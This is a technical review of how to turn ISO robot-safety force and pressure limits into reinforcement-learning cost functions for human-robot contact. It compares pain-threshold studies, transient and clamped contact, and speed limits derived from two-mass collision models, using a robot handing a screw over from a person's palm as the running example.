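# Cost functions for human-robot contact based on biomechanical force and pressure limits

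## Background: contact limits, collaborative robots and learning under constraints

A cost function for human-robot contact turns the force or pressure a robot puts on a person into a number, which a robot that learns by trial and error tries to keep low. An obvious starting point is the safety standard for industrial robots, because one of its annexes lists how much force and pressure a robot may put on each part of the human body. It remains an open question whether a robot trained this way is safe to work beside, for example when a robot arm has to pick up a screw from a person's open palm.

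In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot for this task. They chose it because small parts rest securely on an upturned palm and a gripper reaching for them can easily touch the hand. The robot, a small UR3e industrial arm with a two-fingered gripper, practised in a simulator where a flat plate weighing half a kilogram represented the hand. At every step the program received nine numbers, giving the positions of the gripper and the hand and the gripper's velocity, and output a small displacement in three directions. The only safety requirement was that the force at right angles to the palm stay below 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. This limit came from two papers on modelling contact forces, not from the standard's tables.

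Twelve people then took part in 360 real handovers, and the measured force stayed below 10 newtons. This is a good result, but a separate program capped the arm's speed in all 360 trials, so nobody knows how much force the learned behaviour would have produced without the cap. The experimenters had also asked the participants to be cautious, and some of them moved their hands a little to help the gripper. Those movements probably made the handovers easier, since in 30 separate reaching trials the gripper ended up an average of 4.2 centimetres off target along its worst axis.

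### Two ways to run a robot near people

An engineer setting up this handover in a factory can choose between two main modes of operation. One is speed and separation monitoring, in which sensors track the distance between robot and person, and the robot slows or stops early enough that it never hits anyone while moving. The distance it must keep depends on how fast people move and how long the system takes to react. This mode cannot finish the handover by itself, because the robot would have to stop before reaching the palm.

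Power and force limiting allows contact as long as force and pressure stay within the contact limits. A contact limit is the highest force or pressure that the standard allows on a given body region, such as the face, the chest or the hand. The standard's earlier guidance describes two more modes, hand guiding and a monitored stop, but Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) point out in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that power and force limiting is the only one of the four that accounts for a collision between robot and person. It also makes the robot slower, so Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, expect that plants which need fast motion will often do better with separation monitoring or an ordinary fence.

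DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from the German social accident insurers, explains how power and force limiting works. The robot's control system monitors force or torque, speed and position, and stops the arm when one of them passes a set value. Padding, rounded edges and elastic grippers spread the load. The engineer then measures force and pressure by pressing the robot against a sprung device that imitates the give of the body region, and the robot fails if either exceeds its limit. Both limits are needed because an edge or point, like the tip of the screw, can exceed the pressure limit with a modest force, while a broad or padded surface can overload the tissue beneath the skin without leaving a mark.

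The limits also depend on how long the contact lasts. Transient contact is the initial impact, which lasts less than about half a second. Quasi-static contact is the sustained pressing that follows, for which the standard allows less force and pressure. If the person in the example holds the hand in mid-air, a clumsy gripper movement knocks it downwards and the contact soon ends. But if the back of the hand rests on a workbench, the hand cannot move away, so the same movement hits it and then clamps it until the robot releases it. According to DGUV, the clamping of hands and lower arms determines how engineers must design the tools and set the safety functions in most applications, and pressure is usually the stricter limit.

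### The standard and its present status

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, published the first part of ISO 10218, which covers the robot itself, in 2006. In 2011 it revised that part and added a second on building robots into a workplace. Hartmann and colleagues compared the editions chapter by chapter and found that the 2011 edition named the collaborative modes in one short section and gave no details on how to limit force. ISO published numerical contact limits in 2016 in a supplementary technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016). In February 2025 it published a new Part 2, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), which incorporated most of the specification and kept the contact limits unchanged in Annex M. The new edition also dropped the term "collaborative robot". The foreword and introduction in BSI's *Robotics* (2025), the British edition,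 explain the reason: "Only the application can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application." The application includes the workpiece, the surrounding equipment and the task program, so two identical arms present different risks if one hands over paper tissues and the other hands over hot metal bolts.

Annex M is "informative", meaning that it gives guidance, while Annex L, on the separation distance, is "normative", meaning that it is binding. However, the binding text refers to Annex M for the limits, and Hartmann and colleagues read a new clause on biomechanical limits as an obligation to measure force and pressure. The limits may still change. ISO lists the 2016 specification as current but due for revision, and work on a successor devoted to biomechanical thresholds began in June 2025, according to *Collaborative Safety*, a project entry from the German standards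 institute DIN. Keeping the limits in a table that is easy to replace would make a cost function easier to update.

In the European Union, machinery that follows the standard is presumed to conform to the Machinery Directive once the Official Journal has cited the standard. The United States has its own adaptation, R15.06-2025, which also replaces "cobot" with "collaborative application" (van der Hoeven, 2025, *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard*).

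The standard covers only industrial workplaces where everyone near the robot is a working adult. It excludes healthcare, aids for disabled people, household products and any robot that the public can approach. If the palm in the example belonged to a patient or a child, the limits would not apply and could at best serve as a reference.

### Learning under a cost budget

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. For the palm handover, the policy maps the nine numbers to a displacement of the gripper. The reward rises as the gripper nears the hand and jumps when the gripper reaches the object.

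Safety can enter as a second number. At each step the learner receives a cost, separate from the reward, for unsafe behaviour, for example one unit for every newton above the contact limit. The standard mathematical form of this is the constrained Markov decision process:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d$$

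Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, $r$ the reward, $c$ the cost and $d$ the cost budget. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below one, makes later steps count a little less. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that may happen when the robot follows $\pi$. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average accumulated reward among those whose average accumulated cost stays within the budget.

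A limit on average cost does not distinguish frequent small excesses from rare large ones. Suppose the cost is one unit per newton above the limit, each excess lasts a single step, and the budget is 1. Ignoring discounting, a policy that exceeds the limit by one newton at every handover satisfies the constraint. So does a policy that stays within the limit in 99 handovers out of 100 and exceeds it by 100 newtons in the other, although the person in that handover is exposed to a much larger force. A budget of zero removes this problem, because a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it practically never occurs, but it is harder to show that a trained policy meets this budget than to specify it.

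There are three common ways to use a cost, and Mulkana and colleagues distinguish them similarly. A reward penalty subtracts the weighted cost from the reward, so the learner can accept a harder push in exchange for a quicker grasp if the weights make it worthwhile. A cost constraint keeps the cost separate from the reward, as in the formula above, and rules out policies that exceed the cost limit, however well they do the task. A safety filter, also called a shield, checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces unsafe ones.

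Penalties and constraints shape what the policy learns, while a filter can intervene when the robot acts. The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between safe exploration, which means avoiding damage while the robot is learning, and safe execution, which means keeping to the limits once it is at work. A robot that learns in a simulator can hit the virtual hand without hurting anyone, so safety in the palm handover depends almost entirely on execution.

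Mulkana and colleagues combined a reward term for contact force with a filter. In simulation, a policy rewarded only for reaching the hand pushed harder than 50 newtons in 52 per cent of its attempts. Adding the force term reduced this to 13 per cent, and giving force more weight and adding terms for smooth motion and a slower final approach reduced it to 0.2 per cent. The filter scales down any command that would give the gripper more than 0.30 joules of kinetic energy, which limits its speed to about 0.8 metres per second for the assumed mass of 0.93 kilograms.

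### Fixed applications and a learner that searches

The standard's methods suit applications that do not change. An integrator, the firm that builds the robot into a workplace, lists the tasks, identifies where the robot might plausibly touch a person, and measures the contact there. DGUV names situations to consider, including a worker who reaches in by reflex, leans over to watch or grabs at a falling part. If the engineer has prepared the layout and the robot's path well, a few selected contacts may represent all the others. The guidance calls for new measurements after the program changes.

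A learned policy computes each movement from the observed hand position, so there is no path to inspect in advance. The robot may move quite differently when the hand is five centimetres further to the left. Retraining produces a new policy that behaves differently. Since the 2025 standard counts the task program as part of the application, a retrained policy would seem to need a new assessment, and it is far from clear which few contacts could represent it.

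The more serious problem is that an optimiser searches with only the formula to guide it, whereas a human programmer usually also knows what a force limit is for. The optimiser will settle on any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour no one thought to forbid. A cost function that penalises only force at the palm does not penalise the robot's elbow for swinging into the person's shoulder. A cap on kinetic energy does not limit sustained pressing, because a gripper that has come to rest against a hand on a workbench has no kinetic energy, even though its motors may still be pushing hard. Force, pressure and energy are measurable proxies for the harm one wants to prevent, and a learner can satisfy them in situations where they do not reflect that harm.

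Even the palm handover has a gap of this kind in its reward. Mulkana and colleagues define the safety term as zero if there is no contact and 50 minus the contact force if there is. A touch of 5 newtons therefore earns 45 points before weighting, while a grasp that never loads the hand earns none. The researchers wanted gentle contact, and the measured forces were low. But the safety term would have rewarded a policy for pressing on the palm even if it had found a way to lift the screw without doing so.

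Zanella and colleagues describe safety as emerging from the robot, the task, the surroundings and what people do, and they note that a robot could meet the standard trivially by staying switched off. A cost computed from the contact limits covers one part of this. A rule in the DGUV guidance suggests how much credit an assessor should give it. Engineers taking measurements must not rely on force or speed limits that are not themselves safety functions, and have to switch them off or assume the worst case. A limit that exists only in a trained policy is not a safety function. Under this rule, the forces that matter are those the robot's safety functions would allow if the policy behaved badly, and the purpose of training with a contact cost is to make such behavior rare.

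## Choosing which force and pressure limits to use

The standard sets contact limits for 29 points on the body, grouped into regions. Each point has a force limit in newtons and a pressure limit in newtons per square centimetre, and both apply. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) lists the quasi-static limits beside its own measurements. The table takes four regions from that list and adds the transient limits.

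| Body region | Quasi-static force (N) | Quasi-static pressure (N/cm²) | Transient force (N) | Transient pressure (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face (jaw muscle) | 65 | 110 | not raised | not raised |
| Chest | 140 | 120–170 | 280 | 240–340 |
| Upper arm | 150 | 190–220 | 300 | 380–440 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 190–300 | 280 | 380–600 |

The ranges arise because a region can contain several points with different pressure limits. The hand has nine points, with limits from 190 N/cm² on the back of the non-dominant hand to 300 N/cm² on the pad of the dominant forefinger. For transient contact, the standard generally doubles the quasi-static limit, but it gives no higher limit for the skull and face.

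In the palm handover, the force limit for sustained pressing is 140 newtons, nearly three times the 50 newtons that Mulkana and colleagues allowed, but they set no pressure limit. A force of 10 newtons through a screw tip of three square millimetres would produce about 330 N/cm², more than the standard allows anywhere on the hand for sustained pressing. Strictly, the limits do not apply to such a tip, because the 2016 specification covers only blunt shapes and calls for avoiding sharp contact in every case, as Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) point out in *ISO/TS 15066*.

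### Where the numbers come from

The force and pressure limits have different origins. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the German insurers' research institute first searched the literature and databases for injuries caused by external loads. The results went into the BG/BGIA recommendations of 2009, which gave initial limits for impact force, clamping force and pressure. A later project with the University of Mainz mapped the loads at which people begin to feel pain.

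*ISO/TS 15066 Explained* (2016), an introductory guide from the gripper manufacturer Robotiq, credits the Mainz study with both the force and the pressure limits. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) attributes only the pressure limits to Mainz and describes the limits for blunt contact as preliminary estimates from the literature. The Mainz researchers measured pain, whereas the earlier literature search looked for injury data. DGUV confirms that the permitted load may be based on the onset of either pain or injury, such as swelling or a small bruise. A cost function that adds force excesses to pressure excesses may therefore be adding an estimate of bruising to a measurement of pain.

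Researchers at Mainz tested 100 healthy adults, 57 of them men. They pressed an aluminium plunger slowly against each of the 29 points, and the volunteer stopped the test when the feeling of pressure turned into slight pain. The plunger had a flat face 14 millimetres square with edges rounded to a radius of 2 millimetres, and a sensor film on the face recorded the peak pressure. The pressure limits in the standard correspond to the 75th percentile of the pain thresholds.

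These limits come from an experiment on when healthy adults of working age feel pain from a slow push by a small, fairly blunt object. A designer who uses them in a cost function for fast impacts, cutting edges or frail people is extrapolating from that experiment.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive funded *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots*, a review of the force limits in the 2016 specification, while the specification was still a draft. The reviewers examined the evidence for the limits and the methods of testing them. They also considered human error, how often equipment fails and whether protective clothing would help, because even a well-founded limit doesn't protect people if a fault makes the robot exceed it.

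### What later studies measured

Three later groups repeated the slow pressing with similar equipment. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men aged 20 to 50 at 15 points, using a plunger that had the same area as the Mainz one and moved at a millimetre per second. Han and colleagues tested all 29 points on 40 men in their twenties and continued past the onset of pain to the most each man could bear. Behrens and colleagues tested 28 points on 112 men and women, using both slow pressing and a pendulum. Their physicians did not allow tests on the neck muscle, so the group proposed a neck limit of 1.2 times the temple limit.

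The next table compares pressures at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, in N/cm², for slow pressing with a small hard plunger.

| Point | Standard | Park and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Behrens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaw muscle | 110 | not tested | 23 | 40 |
| Chest muscle | 170 | 95 | 26 | 50 |
| Palm | 260 | 119 | 75–88 | 60 |
| Back of the hand | 190–200 | 234 | 129–148 | 170 |

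For the palm, the standard's limit is roughly 2.2 to 4.3 times the later values and close to the maximum bearable pressure Han and colleagues recorded, 273 to 296 N/cm² at the same percentile. The jaw shows the same pattern, with a limit of 110 N/cm² and a maximum bearable pressure of 118 N/cm². On the back of the hand, however, the standard's limit falls within the range of the later values, so no single factor would correct the whole table.

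Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of pain. Park and colleagues told their volunteers to stop at 4 or 5 on a ten-point scale, which they explained as half the peak pain of shutting a toe in a door. The other two groups told theirs to stop at the first slight or mild pain, which probably explains some of the gap between their values and Park's. It does not explain the gap between their values and those from Mainz, where volunteers also stopped at slight pain.

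Behrens and colleagues investigated that gap with a control group of eleven people and a copy of the Mainz plunger. At the 90th percentile, the Mainz pressures were on average 2.8 times as high as the control group's. The difference was largest at the abdomen, at 335 N/cm² against 49. Applying 335 N/cm² over even one square centimetre takes 335 newtons, yet the Mainz team reported a force threshold of only 36 newtons for the abdomen. The sensor film may be one source of error, because it did not cover all of the plunger's rounded edges and both teams had to estimate the missing values. Behrens and colleagues started a computer simulation to check this method but did not have the budget to finish it.

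These results give good reason to distrust the high pressure limits on soft parts of the body, but they do not establish what should replace them. All the pressure limits that Behrens and colleagues propose for slow pressing come from the same eleven people. For the palm, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 45 to 78 N/cm², well below the standard's limit of 260. For the forehead, it runs from 57 to 252 N/cm², which includes the standard's limit of 130.

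The standard's force limits agree better with experiment for the hand. Using a foam-covered disc 30 millimetres across, Behrens and colleagues found a limit of 150 newtons for both the palm and the back of the hand, against the standard's 140. Their values for the head, trunk and arms are lower than the standard's. For example, they give 40 newtons instead of 65 at the jaw, 60 instead of 140 at the chest muscle, and 100 instead of 150 at the deltoid, the muscle at the top of the upper arm.

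### Impacts and the factor of two

The Mainz team did not test impacts, so the standard's transient limits are multiples of its limits for slow pressing. To test the multiplier, Behrens and colleagues strapped a volunteer's body part in place and struck it with a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms, raising the speed in small steps until the volunteer reported pain. On average, the impact limit was 1.8 times the slow-pressing limit for force and 2.8 times for pressure.

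A ratio of two is therefore a fair average for force and a cautious one for pressure, but the ratio varied between points from 1.1 to 2.7 for force and from 1.4 to 5.6 for pressure. At the deltoid, the proposed force limit rises only from 100 to 110 newtons, so doubling a measured slow-pressing limit there would give a limit that is too high. Some of this variation may be because different groups of volunteers took part in the two kinds of test.

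The pain threshold also depends on the shape of the striking object. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, Han, Park and colleagues (2024) struck the deltoid and thigh of 37 young men with a 13-kilogram pendulum at up to 2 metres per second, leaving the limb free to move. At the deltoid, the 75th percentile of the pain threshold was 272 newtons for an aluminium cylinder with a 40-millimetre radius and 168 newtons for a wedge with a 5-millimetre edge radius. The Behrens study found 115 newtons for strapped-down arms, and the standard allows 300. At the thigh, the cylinder and wedge thresholds were 311 and 255 newtons, compared with 204 in the Behrens study and 440 in the standard.

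The standard's values are the highest, and Han and colleagues relate them to the onset of injury. The measured values all describe the onset of pain, yet at the deltoid they range from 115 to 272 newtons, so a force limit is hard to interpret without knowing the shape of the object and whether the limb could move. Pressure should account for the shape, but the researchers discarded their pressure readings because the sensor film did not fully cover the contact area and was probably too slow to record the peaks, as the force reached its maximum in about 30 to 40 milliseconds.

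### One limit for the whole body or one for each region

The simplest cost function applies the lowest limit for any body region to the whole body. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* uses this kind of calculation. The researchers limited the robot's joint torque to 25 newton metres, which corresponds to a push of about 31 newtons at a reach of 0.8 metres. Because this is below the 65 newtons allowed on the face, they judged close cooperation safe even if a collision occurred. The calculation covers a steady push rather than the peak force of an impact, and it applies limits from healthy adults to people with disabilities.

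A single limit of 65 newtons is less than half the force the standard allows on the hand. It would not restrict the palm handover, where the measured forces stayed below 10 newtons. It becomes restrictive when the robot has to move fast or press hard. Separate limits for each body region are then worth using, provided the robot can detect which region it is touching.

Even separate limits are valid only at the points where they were measured, because pain thresholds vary substantially within small areas of skin, as Behrens and colleagues warn. A cost function must also assign a value to the skin between those points. The cautious choice is the lowest value in the region, which for the hand is 190 N/cm². This choice also removes the need to know which hand is dominant, which Behrens and colleagues considered impossible to tell in a working situation.

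Whether force or pressure is the stricter limit depends on the contact area. If the pressure is even, a contact of 0.54 cm² reaches the standard's two limits for the palm, 140 N and 260 N/cm², at the same time. Smaller contacts reach the pressure limit first, and larger ones reach the force limit first. With the limits that Behrens and colleagues propose, 150 N and 60 N/cm², this threshold rises to 2.5 cm². A cost function that includes only force would then miss painful contacts with many ordinary gripper fingers and workpiece edges.

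Zanella and colleagues suggest recalculating the force limit as the pressure limit times the actual contact area, so that a robot with two square centimetres of contact may move twice as fast as a robot with one. On the palm, two square centimetres would permit 520 newtons, almost four times the listed force limit. The suggestion is safe only if the listed force limit also applies, because a broad surface can overload deeper tissue even when the pressure is harmless.

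### Pain or injury, and for how many people

A cost function could also penalise only injury, not pain. Limits based on the onset of pain make robots slow. Behrens and colleagues cite early studies on volunteers in which bruising or swelling began at about three times the load that first caused pain, and they call for a discussion of whether future standards should use the onset of injury. Han and colleagues recommend maximum bearable pain as the criterion, because it would raise productivity at little additional risk.

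Their evidence is encouraging but narrow. They pressed 40 men to their limit at all 29 points and found some redness and bruising, but a specialist judged that nobody needed hospital treatment. They reported no skin or vascular reaction of grade 3 or above, although two of the example photographs are labeled grade 3. All the men were healthy and under 30, the load rose slowly, and each man could stop it. A worker whom a robot hits unexpectedly may be older or less healthy, and the load may rise too quickly for the worker to stop it.

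Multiplying the standard's limits by three to obtain injury limits would also be wrong. The factor applies to measured pain thresholds, and the standard's pressure limit for the palm is already more than four times the threshold that Behrens and colleagues derived. Until better injury data exist, pain is the more defensible basis for a cost function, and most tasks like the palm handover need far less force anyway.

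Setting a pain limit also means choosing how many people may feel pain. The 75th percentile is the load at which three-quarters of the volunteers had already reported pain, so it is less cautious than it sounds. Robotiq describes the aim of the 2016 specification as contact that causes neither pain nor injury. A limit at this percentile does not achieve that for most people.

Behrens and colleagues provide a formula that lets a designer choose a different percentile. For each point and type of contact, they fitted the share of people who feel pain at or below a load $y$:

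$$F(y)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{\ln y-\beta_0-\beta_1 x}{\alpha}\right)}$$

Here $x$ is the proportion of men in the group, $\beta_0$ sets the typical threshold for women, $\beta_1$ is the shift for men, and $\alpha$ describes how widely people differ. Solving for the load gives the limit for a chosen share $q$:

$$y_q=\exp\!\left(\beta_0+\beta_1 x+\alpha\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)$$

For slow, blunt pressing on the palm, the fitted values are $\beta_0=4.30$, $\beta_1=0.47$ and $\alpha=0.34$, with the load in newtons. The formula predicts pain in about 87 per cent of women and 62 per cent of men at the standard's limit of 140 newtons, and in about 24 per cent of women and 7 per cent of men at the 50 newtons of the palm handover. To keep pain to at most 5 per cent of women, the limit would have to be about 27 newtons. The estimates for women rest on only 13 volunteers and are least reliable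 at such low percentages, but they show that the limit depends strongly on what share of people may feel pain, a choice already built into the standard's table.

Other characteristics are harder to include. Park and colleagues found thresholds 3 to 33 per cent lower in men under 30 than in older men. They also found that heavier men had similar or higher thresholds at all points except the back of the hand and the forefinger. However, *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* cites a study in which obese people had significantly lower thresholds. A designer who does not know who will work beside the robot can use a low percentile of the more sensitive group's thresholds.

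### How readings of the same text diverge

After choosing a table and a percentile, a designer still has to decide which contacts count as transient. Kirschner and colleagues found that the 2016 specification defines the term in two ways. It first calls contact transient if the body part can recoil and quasi-static if it cannot, but later adds duration to both definitions. A robot that hits a hand on a workbench and withdraws within half a second fits neither of the later definitions, because the contact is brief but the hand cannot recoil.

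They identified five ways to assess such a contact. Three treat it as transient and calculate a permissible speed from the limit of 280 newtons, with different assumptions about the masses of the hand and the robot. The other two require measuring the force. One compares it with the quasi-static limit of 140 newtons because the hand cannot move, and the other with 280 newtons because the contact is short.

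If the calculation treats the hand as free to recoil, the four commercial robots in the study may move at 1.25 to 1.29 metres per second. Kirschner and colleagues did not test these speeds because they expected forces above the 500 newtons their measuring device could withstand. If the calculation treats the hand as immovable, the permissible speed falls to between 0.28 and 0.40 metres per second. Even then, the measured force exceeded 280 newtons in five of eight tests, with a maximum of 427. For contact with a person's back, the same assumption produced forces of 147 to 311 newtons, well below the limit of 420, so the robots moved more slowly than they needed to.

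Kirschner and colleagues recommend using separate words for whether the body part can move and for the phase of the contact. A cost function can record both, since a contact may be clamped and transient at once. They consider that applying the 140-newton limit to a robot that withdraws quickly makes it unnecessarily slow. But the higher limit depends on that withdrawal, and under the DGUV rule on measurements, an engineer may rely on the withdrawal only if a safety function guarantees it. For a hand resting on a workbench beside a robot without such a function, the cost should start at 140 newtons or less.

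## Converting robot speed into predicted contact force

The contact limits are forces and pressures, so to judge whether a robot's speed is acceptable, a designer has to predict the force a collision at that speed would produce. The standard offers a simple model for this, which treats the robot and the body region as two masses with a spring between them.

### Two masses and a spring

The robot's effective mass $m_R$ is the mass it presents at the contact point along the direction of impact, and $m_H$ is the same quantity for the body region. The spring represents the soft tissue, and its stiffness $k$ is the force needed to compress it by one unit of length. The speed $v$ is the robot's speed relative to the body region at impact, which equals the robot's own speed if the body region is at rest.

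On impact the spring slows the robot and pushes the body region along. The compression is greatest at the moment when both move at the same speed $v_*$. The model contains no outside forces, so the total momentum stays the same:

$$m_R v=(m_R+m_H)\,v_*\quad\Rightarrow\quad v_*=\frac{m_R}{m_R+m_H}\,v$$

At that moment the two masses together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the impact. The difference is the transferred energy $E$, which has gone into deforming the tissue:

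$$E=\tfrac12 m_R v^2-\tfrac12(m_R+m_H)v_*^2=\tfrac12\,\mu v^2,\qquad \frac1\mu=\frac1{m_R}+\frac1{m_H}$$

Here $\mu$ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring under a force $F$ stores the energy $F^2/2k$. If no energy turns into heat on the way, as Zanella and colleagues assume in their derivation, the two energies are equal. This gives the peak force, and also the highest speed that keeps the force within a limit $F_{\max}$:

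$$F=v\sqrt{k\mu},\qquad v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{k\mu}}$$

Doubling the speed doubles the force, while doubling the robot's mass raises it by at most 41 per cent.

The standard reaches the same formula by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the two bodies stay together. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, call this assumption highly conservative because most real impacts fall between sticking together and rebounding perfectly. Zanella and colleagues argue that the rebound makes no difference because the tissue has already passed its greatest compression when the bodies separate. They are right within this model, so a designer gains nothing by correcting for the rebound.

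### A free hand and a clamped hand

The standard also supplies the body's side of the calculation. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce its table, which gives the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. For the robot, Zanella and colleagues use the Franka Emika Panda, a light arm whose effective mass without a gripper is 5.545 kilograms by the standard's method. If this arm hits a free hand at 0.25 metres per second, the reduced mass is 0.541 kilograms and the predicted force is

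$$F=0.25\sqrt{75\,000\times0.541}\approx 50\ \text{N}$$

A clamped hand cannot recoil, so it acts like an infinitely heavy one. The reduced mass then equals the robot's whole effective mass:

$$F=0.25\sqrt{75\,000\times5.545}\approx 161\ \text{N}$$

The force on the free hand is well below both the 140-newton limit for quasi-static contact and the 280-newton limit for transient contact. The force on the clamped hand is between the two limits, so whether the movement passes depends on whether the designer classifies a brief blow to a trapped hand as quasi-static or transient.

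The predicted force on the free hand is sensitive to assumptions about the person. If a tense wrist made the forearm move with the hand, the body's effective mass might be closer to the 2 kilograms the standard gives for the lower arm, and the force would rise to 83 newtons. If the hand were instead moving towards the robot at 0.5 metres per second, the relative speed would be 0.75 metres per second and the force about 151 newtons.

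The robot has 0.173 joules of kinetic energy in both cases, but the free hand absorbs only a tenth of it. At greatest compression, the robot and hand are moving together at 0.23 metres per second. If a workbench is a few centimetres behind the hand, the robot can then trap the hand against it while still moving at almost its original speed.

This difference matters for filters that cap a robot's kinetic energy. The quasi-static limit allows hand tissue to store 0.13 joules, and the transient limit allows 0.52 joules. Capping the robot's total kinetic energy at such a value assumes that the person is clamped in every contact. Zanella and colleagues object that this makes the robot needlessly slow when the person can recoil.

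The filter in the palm handover allowed 0.30 joules, which corresponds to 212 newtons on a clamped hand. These figures hold only if the assumed mass of 0.93 kilograms is correct. At the permitted speed of 0.8 metres per second, an arm with the Panda's effective mass would carry about 1.8 joules and exert more than 500 newtons on a clamped hand.

Zanella and colleagues also claim that the standard can understate the risk of clamped contact, because it lowers the force limit but leaves the mass of the body region unchanged. With the 140-newton limit and a hand of 0.6 kilograms, the standard's formula permits about 0.7 metres per second. If the hand is held from behind, the clamped formula predicts 448 newtons at that speed. The standard's formula therefore underestimates the force by a factor of $\sqrt{1+m_R/m_H}$, which is 3.2 for the hand but only 1.07 for the chest, because the chest's effective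 mass of 40 kilograms hardly moves on impact even when it is not clamped.

The criticism applies to one reading of the standard. Kirschner and colleagues find that the 2016 specification provides a model for transient contact but none for clamped contact. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) model clamped contact by treating the hand's mass as infinite, which avoids the error. A cost function should make the same assumption wherever clamping is possible.

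### Two estimates of the robot's effective mass

The standard estimates the robot's effective mass as the payload plus half the mass of all its moving parts. The final draft of the 2025 edition still used this estimate, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). The method needs only these two masses, but they can be hard to obtain. Kirschner and colleagues tested four commercial robots and found reliable manufacturer's data on the moving masses for only one.

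A real arm presents a different mass in each posture and direction. The configuration-dependent formula accounts for this:

$$m_u(q)=\big(u^{\top}\Lambda^{-1}(q)\,u\big)^{-1},\qquad \Lambda^{-1}(q)=J(q)\,M(q)^{-1}J(q)^{\top}$$

Here $q$ is the set of joint angles and $u$ is the direction of impact. The matrix $M$ describes how strongly the joints resist acceleration, and $J$ converts joint speeds into the velocity of the contact point. Together they give $\Lambda^{-1}$, which describes how easily the contact point moves when pushed. The more easily it moves along $u$, the smaller the effective mass. An arm with a bent elbow usually moves easily, but a fully stretched arm pushed along its length hardly moves, so the formula gives a very large effective mass. Engineers call such a posture singular, and the 2016 specification advises against contact near one.

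Half the moving mass is an unsafe estimate wherever the arm's effective mass is higher, but Benzi and colleagues expect it to be too high in most cases, which errs on the safe side. Zanella and colleagues' calculations for the Panda support this. They placed the gripper end of the arm at points on a five-centimetre grid and computed the effective mass in 20 directions at each point. Their average speed limits correspond to an effective mass of roughly 1.7 kilograms, less than a third of the standard's 5.545 kilograms. But a speed limit based on the average is too high for any posture with an above-average effective mass, so a cost function should compute the mass for each posture.

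The configuration-dependent formula is unsafe when its inputs are wrong. An unrecorded workpiece in the gripper makes the robot heavier than the formula assumes, and a person may enter the robot's path from an unexpected direction. During training, a learner can also reduce a cost based on this formula by choosing postures with a low computed mass instead of slowing down, which protects people only if the inertia data are accurate.

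Software can also make the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter. In simulation, a controller proposed by Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi did this, which allowed higher speeds under the standard's formula. In the example above, however, the force on the free hand peaks after about 4 milliseconds, so the benefit in a real collision depends on whether the sensors and motors can respond within that time.

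### Speed limits by body region

Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for the Panda for all twelve body regions. The table shows the limits for six of these regions, in metres per second. "Free" values use the transient limit and assume the body region can recoil, while "clamped" values use the quasi-static limit and assume it cannot. "Posture-based" values are averages over postures and directions, calculated with the configuration-dependent mass, and "half-mass" values use the standard's mass estimate. The second row for the hand is recalculated from the standard's own force limits.

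| Body region | Effective mass (kg) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Free, posture-based | Free, half-mass | Clamped, half-mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 4.4 | 75 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Neck | 1.2 | 50 | 1.62 | 1.36 | 0.29 |
| Chest | 40 | 25 | 1.55 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Lower arm | 2 | 40 | 1.69 | 1.32 | 0.34 |
| Hand, as published | 0.6 | 75 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 0.31 |
| Hand, from 140 and 280 N | 0.6 | 75 | 1.55 | 1.39 | 0.22 |
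| Lower leg | 75 | 60 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.22 |

The standard sets the effective mass of the lower leg at 75 kilograms, the mass of the whole body, because a standing person cannot pull the leg back.

The published speeds follow from the standard's force limits for nine body regions, including the face at 65 newtons, but not for the hand, skull and chest. For the hand, the speeds imply limits of about 200 newtons for clamped contact and 400 for free contact, while the standard sets 140 and 280. The implied limits are about 120 newtons instead of 130 for the skull, and about 154 instead of 140 for the chest.

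The hand figure may come from the standard's pressure limit of 200 N/cm² for the back of the dominant hand, since Zanella and colleagues describe obtaining force limits by multiplying pressure by a nominal area of 1 cm². That calculation does not reproduce the chest figure, so the origin of these limits remains uncertain. A designer should use the recalculated row, because the formula predicts a force of 400 N on a free hand at the published speed of 1.99 m/s.

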